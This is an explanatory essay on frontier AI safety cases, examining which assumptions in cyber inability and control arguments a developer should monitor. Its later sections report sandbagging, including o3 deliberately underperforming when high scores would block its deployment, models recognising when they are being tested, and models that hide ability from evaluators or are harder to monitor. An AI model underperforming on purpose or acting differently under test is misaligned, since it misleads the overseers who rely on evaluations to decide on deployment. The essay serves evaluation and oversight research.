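# Choosing which assumptions to monitor in frontier AI inability and control safety cases

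## Safety cases and the assumptions they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms in Britain have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The developer carries the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) presumes that a system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly otherwise. It divides a case into four parts: the objectives (what counts as safe enough), the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope (the conditions under which the case holds).

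For an AI model, those conditions can change quickly after release. Users find better prompts, programmers connect the model to new tools, and the developer may train it further. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvement from prompting and supporting software, plus extra training on the order of a tenth of the original computing power. They require a new case once the model exceeds those allowances. An assumption is anything that must be true for the case to hold, and one that is correct at release can become false within six months.

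Safety cases come from the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) requires licensed sites to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and to arrange periodic reviews of it. Other industries adopted the idea after accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) describes how the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led Britain to require cases offshore, during a wider move from rules that prescribe a design to goals that an operator must show it has met. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s and the notations for drawing one to the 1990s. Frontier AI researchers took up the method in 2024, when *Safety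 Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues) set out how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The same year, the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) began planning sketches of cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. It is hard to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do, though most practitioners consider them effective.

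### One step of a case, taken apart

Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) is a notation for laying out a safety case as a tree. The developer puts a broad claim at the top and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE for a case about cyberattacks. One step of that case, slightly simplified, contains all the parts that matter here.

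Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model cannot help a novice find software flaws. Nobody can test that directly, since there are too many novices and too much software. So the developer replaces it with a claim that a test can settle, namely that the model failed a particular set of tasks, each of which hides a flaw in some code. The evidence is the transcripts and scores from the test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe this kind of step as the passage from "something measured" to "something useful". Here, the developer measured the model's failure on the tasks, but a decision-maker cares about whether the model can help a novice.

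Getting from one to the other takes a further statement, that the tasks and the test conditions represent real attempts to find flaws. This is the side-claim, the statement that must be true for the step to be valid. Bloomfield and Rushby spell out the logic. Write C for the useful claim, S for the measured claim and W for the side-claim. The step is then

S ∧ W → C

which reads "if S and W are both true, C is true". Without W, nothing about C follows from S. A model could fail fifty puzzles from a student competition and still be good at reading through the untidy code of a water company's control system.

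A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might fail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, sort defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as when a novice has used the model to find a flaw in live software. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as a bug in the scoring program that marked right answers wrong. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim. Goemans and colleagues worry, for example, that commercial pressure could lead testers to choose tasks at which the model does badly. The scores would then be accurate, but the inference would still fail because the side-claim would be false.

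When a defeater turns out to be true, Bloomfield and Rushby generally treat the claim it hits as unsupported rather than false. If the tasks prove unrepresentative, the developer loses its reason for believing that the model can't help novices, but this doesn't show that the model can. The developer can then write better tasks, change the model, or keep the defeater as a residual doubt, meaning one it cannot remove and whose risk it has assessed and accepted. A residual doubt might be that the tasks cover the most common programming languages but leave out the obscure ones. Bloomfield and Rushby let such a doubt stand only if the chance of having misjudged it, combined with the worst that could follow, stays below a threshold. They also warn that minor doubts accumulate, so ten of a kind might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

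### Supported, stated and unstated assumptions

The side-claim that the tasks are representative is an assumption the developer can support. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking experts, and having people of different skill levels attempt the tasks so that scores can be matched to skill levels. This support is partial, because people in a study have different motives and constraints from people attacking a real target, but a reviewer can inspect and challenge it.

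Other assumptions appear in a case without any support. CAE allows this, and Goemans and colleagues do it several times, though the instances are not equally worrying. One unsupported claim is that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition. Another is that they have identified every relevant aspect of the test tasks, which could easily be false. The diagram shows both simply as assumptions. For drafts, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a placeholder side-claim that reads "something missing here", which keeps a gap visible in the diagram until someone deals with it. Conditions of this sort deserve attention because they are often the main source of residual doubt, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) observe in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

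Some assumptions are never written down. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined an argument by Google DeepMind about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, that is, had such goals, but the supporting argument covered only harm through scheming in a particular kind of use inside the company. A reader who relied on the headline claim would have assumed, probably without noticing, that the result also held in other settings. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other routes to harm.

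Requiring a side-claim for every step of the argument is one way to expose unstated assumptions. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who claims to need at most seven days to take a model offline after detecting a new type of attack. The seven days cover confirming the incident, revising the safety case and running the emergency shutdown. The times add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Stating that condition as a side-claim lets a reviewer check it, for example by asking who is on duty at the weekend.

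### Inability and control arguments

A safety case's assumptions depend heavily on the kind of argument it uses. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm even without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues set the demanding standard that the model should be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. The claim about novices and software flaws is an inability argument. A control argument is that the model cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it. For example, the model might be able to develop a weapon if it had unrestricted internet access, but the developer restricts its access and monitors what it does.

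Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to move to control as models grow more capable. For still more powerful models, they describe arguments that a model will behave well although it could do harm, and arguments that rely on the judgment of trusted AI advisers. An inability argument depends mainly on facts about the model and its tests: that the tasks were representative, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the model will not become more able during the period the case covers. A control argument also needs facts about the model's working environment to stay true: who can reach the model, which systems it can touch, who reviews its output, and how fast those reviewers can act.

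For control cases, Clymer and colleagues cautiously assume that some models and users will pursue the best strategy available to them, and they have a red team (testers who play the attacker) try to get past the safeguards. If the red team fails, that result is weak evidence about other safeguards or settings. AISI therefore wants a control case to specify the deployment environment, the control mechanisms and the limits on the red team, such as whether its members may refine a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions) over repeated attempts.

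Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined what happens when one company adopts a model developed by another. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, wants an AI agent to write code for robots that share a workspace with people. They built a control argument for RobotCorp around DeepMind's scheming case, which they used as a ready-made component. They had to withdraw the inherited justification for code oversight, and they also found problems with timing. There is a delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and the model's abilities may grow while the case is still in force. Some of the agent's code is also already in robots that the company has shipped, so switching off the agent does not remove that code. A laboratory that uses the same agent only on its own research code could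 leave the problem of shipped code out of its safety case.

Inability and control arguments are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. DeepMind's case is an inability case, but its reasoning was still about one internal setting. The difference is one of degree, but it is large. A developer can retest a model in its own laboratory, whereas customers, reviewers and network administrators determine many of the facts a control argument depends on.

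### Too many assumptions to track them all

Nobody seems to have counted the assumptions in a full safety case for a frontier model, and such a case may not exist yet. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that researchers cannot yet produce full and correct ones. A rough estimate might assume three areas of harm, five ways of causing each, two sets of test tasks for each way, and four side-claims for each set: the tasks are representative, the pass mark is right, the testing drew out the model's full ability, and the scoring was sound. That makes 120 assumptions, not counting unstated ones or those about safeguards and the setting, so a total in the hundreds is plausible.

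Small doubts about individual components add up in a large safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment of a cyber case with only seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each to give 95% confidence in its top-level claim. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the arithmetic behind that figure for general use, because it almost entirely ignores how the parts of an argument relate to one another, and several independent lines of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence. The figure does fit a case in which every component has to hold, and long stretches of inability and control arguments appear to have this structure.

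A developer cannot closely monitor hundreds of assumptions, and it doesn't need to. Some are true by definition, and others are hard to measure, such as the assumption that the safety case's list of attacks includes every important type. Monitoring each of the rest takes staff time and repeated testing, so the developer has to choose among them, either by scoring them or by judgement.

The loss of a British military aircraft shows what can happen when nobody chooses which assumptions to monitor. In 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people aboard. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled his inquiry's finding that the manufacturers had spent four years on the aircraft's safety case and failed to close off or properly mitigate 40% of the risks, including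 the fatal one. The inquiry also found that few of the people who flew and maintained the plane knew the case existed. He said that military safety cases in general gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and then sat on shelves. Feakins and colleagues see a related weakness in frontier AI safety cases, which they say concentrate on release, while older industries maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired.

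Tracking an assumption means checking over time whether it still holds. Writers on AI safety often call this "monitoring", but they also use that word for watching an AI's actions or reasoning. A monitor in this second sense is a person or system that does the watching, such as a second model that reads all the code a coding agent writes and flags whatever looks like sabotage. The monitor is a safeguard, and "the monitor catches nearly all sabotage" is an assumption about it. That assumption can fail when a new version of the agent writes subtler code. The monitor's output would not reveal the failure, because a monitor that misses more sabotage raises fewer alarms, and the agent would then seem to be attempting less sabotage. To track the assumption, the developer's staff could plant known bad code every month and count how much of it the monitor flags.

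## The assumptions in a cyber inability case

Goemans and colleagues published their cyber template in November 2024. It sets out the claims and kinds of evidence in a safety case for an imaginary model, and a developer would add its own test results. Each part is labelled with a letter (C for a claim, E for evidence, D for a defeater) and a number, and an x at the end marks a side-claim. The top claim, C1.1, is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" with a number because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. Someone outside the case has to weigh the benefits and decide how much risk is acceptable.

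### From cyber risk to a test score

In a complete safety case, C1.1 would appear alongside similar claims about other dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control over the AI. Dividing the risk this way requires a side-claim, C1.X, that the developer has thought of every major danger and that the separate risks, each acceptable on its own, do not add up to an unacceptable total. The second part is easy to forget. The same problem arises when the developer divides cyber risk among kinds of attack, and in their example of that step, Goemans and colleagues simply assume that the total is acceptable.

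The developer next divides cyberattacks into conventional ones (C2.1) and novel ones (C2.2). The side-claim, C2.x, is that these two kinds cover every attack that matters. This is the claim that needs no evidence because it is true by definition, although the definitions in the template's glossary leave a small gap. The glossary defines conventional attacks by techniques that are well understood and already in use, and novel ones by unknown methods that draw on speculative AI abilities. A technique that investigators have seen once and don't yet understand fits neither definition. Rewording the definitions would close that gap, so this claim doesn't need monitoring.

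For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, C3.1, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare, who wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure such as the water supply. The claim is that the AI cannot uplift this person, meaning that it cannot help them perform as well as someone in a higher tier. Goemans and colleagues list seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced state. The tier above the analyst is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.

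A developer cannot test every combination of attacker, method and target, so it tests at least the easiest ones. AISI argues in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that a model that cannot manage the easiest harmful actions is very likely to fail at harder ones too. The side-claim C3.x is that the developer has chosen the right risk models. For that to be true, the developer must not have overlooked an easier route to harm, and what is hard for people must also be hard for the AI. The second condition looks doubtful, because AISI later reported from its own tests, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. A model could therefore fail at an attack that is easy for people and succeed at a harder one that the developer never tested.

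Next, the developer substitutes test tasks, which the template calls proxy tasks, for real attacks. These are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string of characters from a target system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them, each with a pass mark. The side-claim C4.x is that the tasks and pass marks are adequate, meaning that a model that scores below the mark is no concern for this risk model.

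Goemans and colleagues break adequacy down further into two claims and a side-claim. C5.1 is that the tasks predict success in real attacks. C5.2 is that the pass mark separates scores that would help an attacker from scores that wouldn't. To set the pass mark, the testers need to know how analysts and apprentices perform with only internet search. The side-claim, C5.x, is that the tasks and the pass mark are the only aspects that matter. The template doesn't support C5.x, and one of its own defeaters is a reason to doubt it, since skills may interact in ways that the combined scores fail to reflect, so the scores would misrepresent what a model could do in a real attack. One could reply that combining scores is part of setting the pass mark, but then C5.2 needs to include that step explicitly.

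Finally, the developer chooses how to run the tests. It can automate them completely, have a person give the model hints, or run an uplift experiment in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. Claim C6.x is that the chosen methods suit the risk model. An attacker with some programming skill could build an agent around the model that hacks better than the attacker can, and an experiment in which people only chat with the model would miss this. The level below contains the test scores, a side-claim that the testers drew out the model's full ability (C7.x), and another that they have identified the main ways of failing to do so (C8.x), which again has no evidence.

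### What the notation exposes

CAE allows only a few kinds of argument step, which makes hidden assumptions easier to find. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes five, which researchers identified by analysing real safety cases. Breaking a claim into parts requires a side-claim that no part is missing, and substituting one thing for another requires a side-claim that the substitute represents the original. Bloomfield and Rushby expect such strict conditions to rule out many errors as the author builds the case.

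A reviewer can therefore work through the diagram almost mechanically, asking what each split leaves out and whether each replacement is a good stand-in. In this template, C1.X, C2.x, C3.x, C5.x and C8.x are claims of completeness, and C4.x is a claim of representativeness. C6.x is a bit of both, since the testers need enough methods as well as suitable ones.

A reviewer can't use this procedure to find out which part is missing. Goemans and colleagues call completeness perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases, and they leave open how anyone would know they had found all the relevant risk models.

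The procedure also misses some assumptions because they do not belong to any one step. For example, the top claim is about deployment, which may last for years, but no side-claim specifies how long the test results stay valid. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often build on models that someone else maintains and may update without notice. Such a company cannot assume that it is still running the model it assessed.

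The case also assumes that an AI adds risk only by lifting a human attacker into a higher tier, which is the only kind of "uplift" C2.1 covers. This leaves out an AI that lets an apprentice attack a thousand targets instead of ten without making any single attack more skilful. It also leaves out an AI that carries out attacks on its own. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. The completeness check at C3.x is unlikely to catch them, because the wording of the claim above it already excludes them.

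### The eight defeaters

Goemans and colleagues list eight ways in which the case could fail, and for most of them they suggest at least a partial remedy.

| Defeater | What could go wrong | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| D2.1 | A novel attack does its harm before the developer can notice and respond | None given |
| D2.2 | The developer has strong incentives not to shut down or withdraw the model | None given |
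| D3.1 | Some attack methods are secret for reasons of national security, so the risk models omit them | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| D5.1 | Testers choose tasks at which the model does badly | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks |
| D5.2 | Combined scores do not reflect the full range of real-world ability | Outside validation, or a common standard for tasks |
| D8.1 | Outsiders find ways to improve similar models and keep them secret | Set the pass marks conservatively |
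| D8.2 | Attackers have better training data than the testers, or the testers' own examples suit the model badly | Set the pass marks conservatively |
| D8.3 | A scheming model hides its ability even after further training meant to reveal it | Watch for sudden jumps in ability between related models |

These defeaters can arise at different times. If testers choose tasks that make the model look safe, the case is flawed from the start, and a reviewer can look for the flaw before release. Outsiders can make secret improvements at any time after release. The two defeaters without a remedy both concern how the developer responds to a novel attack, the part of the case that depends most on events after release. Goemans and colleagues say that a full safety case should set out remedies for both.

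### What the developer tracks after release

The template has the developer monitor two things once the model is in use, the first of which is novel attacks. The developer can't test a model on attacks nobody has thought of, so it has to watch for them in the world. E2.1 is evidence that it does this well enough. The developer should track how people use the model and what attackers in general are doing, with help from government bodies and specialist firms, and it can join networks where companies share reports of attacks. E2.2 is a written protocol for revising the safety case when it finds one, and E2.3 is an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

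The emergency protocol cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because the copies stay in circulation. Barrett and colleagues describe a deeper difficulty with E2.1. A developer can't be confident of spotting an attack whose form it doesn't know, so some doubt will remain. To accept that doubt, the developer has to assess how much harm a missed attack might cause, which it can't do convincingly for an attack nobody has imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, that is, arguing that the damage would be tolerable even if the developer missed the attack.

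Second, the developer follows outside progress in elicitation (E8.2) by reading public leaderboards and programmers' forums to see how others get better performance from similar models.

Goemans and colleagues do not explain why the list stops there. The most likely reason is that they wrote the template to inform a release decision. Tests can answer questions about conventional attacks before that decision, so the evidence on them looks complete. No test can reveal an unknown attack or next year's elicitation technique. On that view, the developer monitors the assumptions it could not test, but test results can also go out of date.

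The pass mark is an example, because it depends on how well an analyst would do without the developer's model. The template's baseline is an analyst with internet search, but the glossary also gives that analyst access to commercial AI models, which keep improving. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An analyst with one of those open-weight models would probably do better than one with only a search engine. The developer could raise the pass mark to match, but then its own model could become steadily more dangerous and still pass. If it keeps the old mark, it will be measuring uplift for a kind of attacker that is now rare. Either choice might be defensible, but someone has to recognise that it needs to be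 made.

Such assumptions would be easy to add because the revision protocol already covers changes in context generally. A developer could start a revision if its baseline changed, just as it would for a new kind of attack.

### Does the claim about novel attacks lack an argument?

Feakins and colleagues object to how Goemans and colleagues support C2.2, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues place the evidence about the lookout and the two protocols directly beneath the claim, with no argument in between. Feakins and colleagues think this misses a core aspect of safety case notation, that an argument should explain why the evidence justifies the claim.

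The objection is too strict as a general rule about notation. Every branch of a CAE diagram must eventually end with evidence that directly supports a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists this step, "evidence incorporation", among the standard ones. Feakins and colleagues use a different notation for their example, but its lowest goals also rest directly on evidence.

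The objection is a good one when applied to C2.2. Monitoring and response protocols can't establish that a model poses no risk of novel attacks in the way that a test score can establish that it fell below the apprentice mark. At most, they can show that the developer would notice an attack and withdraw the model before the damage became unacceptable. For that, the developer must notice soon enough and act soon enough, and the damage in the meantime must be tolerable. The template includes none of these conditions as side-claims, although D2.1 and D2.2 contradict the first two. They may have been omitted only for brevity, since *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that outlines often leave side-claims out and that a real case would have to state and justify them.

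Barrett and colleagues supplied much of the missing argument in February 2025, a year before the objection. They combine their seven-day limit for taking a model offline with a claim that a novel attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. They base the damage claim on the premise that no earlier novel attack caused a greater loss in the seven days after its detection. The figures are invented for illustration, but they make the assumptions visible. A reader can ask whether the developer would detect an attack within a day, as the sketch requires, and whether managers would follow the emergency protocol when it cost them money. The premise about past attacks also leaves out damage done before detection, and Barrett and colleagues note that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices.

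Once the argument is written out, C2.2 looks closer to a control argument than an inability claim, because it depends on the developer reacting if the model makes a novel attack possible.

### What happened to the top claim

In early 2024, AI models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks. By 2025 they completed 50%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and one model had begun to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

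AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, with 71.4% on expert tasks and 99% on the tier below. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did best on the network simulation, ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

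The simulated network had no defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that it could break into a well-protected company. The research group Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It is less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because companies were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

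These doubts make little difference to the template, because its threshold is apprentice-level skill. A developer could not honestly complete it for a model like Mythos Preview. The top claim would be unsupported, and the developer would need another argument for it. Anthropic at first restricted the model to a few major technology companies, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. Restricted access is a safeguard, so it belongs in a control argument. A case written in 2024 for a weaker model could still be sound for that model.

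A developer who followed the template would probably have missed this when monitoring for novel attacks. Finding and exploiting a software flaw is a conventional attack, and the template uses it as its worked example. What changed was that an AI could now carry it out. The template's wider monitoring of trends among attackers would have picked up some signs, but incidents are reported only after harm has begun. Philip Fox observes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical in 2025, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

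Tracking progress in elicitation would have worked better, partly by luck. One of the leaderboards Goemans and colleagues recommend is Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. They include it to reveal better elicitation techniques, but rising scores would also have shown that new models were getting better at hacking. Cybench would be little use for that now because, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview has essentially saturated it.

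Tracking the gap between the best models' scores and the pass mark would have given the clearest warning, but the template does not call for this. When AISI introduced the template, it said that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. A developer who plotted apprentice-level results would have seen them rise about fivefold in under two years, and could have started work on a control argument for its next model.

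Extrapolating from the plot would have given the right direction but too slow a rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means tasks become almost six times as long in a year rather than just under three times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A newer version of Mythos Preview, released under the same name, later finished the company-network simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three. A developer who tested only models with new names would have missed that improvement.

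## The assumption that testing drew out the model's full ability

A low score on a hacking test shows only that the model did not do the tasks with the prompts, tools and time that the testers gave it. An inability case also has to cover attackers with better tools and more patience, so it needs side-claim C7.x, that the testers drew out as much ability as the risk model requires.

The condition is easier to see as an inequality. Let s be the measured score, t the score at which the model becomes dangerous, and g the most that a realistic attacker could add to s while the case is in force. The claim of inability holds only if

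s + g < t

s comes from testing, and t comes from the scores of people at different skill levels. Nobody can measure all of g, because part of it depends on techniques that do not exist yet. Goemans and colleagues say g might be large because the testers put in too little effort or because the model was sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The safety case has to rule out the first under claim C8.1 and the second under C8.2.

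### Too little effort by the testers

How much effort testers should put into elicitation depends on the attacker. Light elicitation may be enough for a novice typing questions into a chat window, but for a state's hackers, Goemans and colleagues expect testers to use the best known methods. These include well-tuned prompts, tools such as a web browser, a scaffold (software that lets a model plan, run commands and check its own work) and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Testers should refine these methods on a separate set of practice tasks until the model stops failing for accidental reasons and further work brings diminishing gains.

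The developer then documents the process and gives the report and transcripts to an independent reviewer. The reviewer can notice that the model kept failing because a command timed out, but will find it much harder to notice that testing left out a technique neither side has heard of. This is why following outside progress matters (E8.2).

If testers work until gains shrink, the point at which they stop depends on what they vary. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling the usual maximum of 16 million tokens raised the share of tasks solved by 0.3 percentage points. Testers who varied only the budget would have concluded that they had reached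 the limit. But letting the models submit more than one answer, and counting a task as solved if any answer was right, added 14.4 points. That way of counting suits cyberattacks, since an attacker needs only one exploit that works.

On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues counted as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement, so the remaining gains may have been small for some models. Still, a developer who stopped testing there would have to record the continuing improvement as a residual doubt.

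Even diligent testers can miss abilities that others could draw out with secret techniques (D8.1) or that attackers could draw out with better training data (D8.2). Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software flaws. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. The estimates averaged 62% for D8.1, 73% for D8.2, and 19% for D8.3, the possibility that a scheming model hides its ability even after fine-tuning. Copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right. Still, the ordering was reasonable for early 2025, and it suggests that developers should worry about outside progress first.

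A conservative pass mark leaves room for g, but how much room it needs to leave depends on how large the gains usually are.

### Gains on a model that has not changed

C7.x can become false while a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed.

Larger computing budgets are one cause. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of tasks, with ten attempts per task. In half of the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right. They kept the scaffold and prompts the same and used deliberately simple techniques, so their results are a lower bound on the gains from using more tokens.

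| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

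For the two large averages, the spread between models is nearly as large as the average itself, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. A developer therefore can't take a standard allowance for g from these numbers. They do show that 12 points is an ordinary gain on some kinds of task, but a test at one fixed budget can't show whether a task is of that kind. The problem also grows with each generation of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may be too small for its successor. Token prices matter too, because the template's analyst has $1,000 to spend, which buys a run twice as long if the price halves.

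The choice of scaffold can also keep a test from drawing out a model's full ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks, using five models and planning three attempts at each task. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a simple loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks varied by 28 points across scaffolds, or by 14 if runs that crashed because of a software fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by about 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this.

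The simple loop also used different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. This weakens the study as a comparison of scaffolds, but it matters less here because an attacker can adopt new tools as easily as a new scaffold. Starace also cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the software bugs in a standard test with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

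Other inability arguments have the same weakness. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) propose a case that a model cannot manipulate a company's staff into weakening its safeguards. Their evidence is that the model fails manipulation tests after a red team has tried to draw the ability out, but they also observe that such abilities grow with the computing power a model uses while answering.

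### Sandbagging

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. They also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case that covers only misuse. The second point is doubtful, because a model that underperformed only in tests would still give an attacker its full help.

The first point is out of date. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model o3 answers questions after learning that scoring above a certain level will block its deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at a late stage of its capability training. Over the same period, the share of samples in which it reasoned about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. The paper also describes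 a version of the test in which low scores blocked deployment. Reasoning about being in a test grew during capability training only in the version where high scores blocked deployment.

Researchers disagree about whether this was strategic. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, argue that o3 may have misunderstood what the user wanted. They rewrote the scenario in two ways that made the user's intent clearer, and the sandbagging disappeared both times. But one rewrite labelled the consequences as notes that models should ignore, which o3 could have taken as an instruction to do its best. More generally, anyone who tries enough rewordings will probably find one that stops a given misbehaviour.

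Whether o3 was trying to secure its deployment or had misread the request, the testers recorded less than it could do, which matters more to an inability case than the motive does. The motive is more relevant to choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions would help a confused model but might do nothing about a strategic one. Hidden underperformance can also arise by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only leave it hidden in the model.

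Evidence from real use is more reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The lack of detected sandbagging is therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than it would be for a model less able to control its reasoning.

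### Recognising a test

A model that underperforms only in tests has to recognise them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests, including runs of the hacking tasks in Cybench, and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

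These figures measure what models can do when asked whether they are being tested, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Readings of a model's internal activity give some idea of how often that happens. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test and in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

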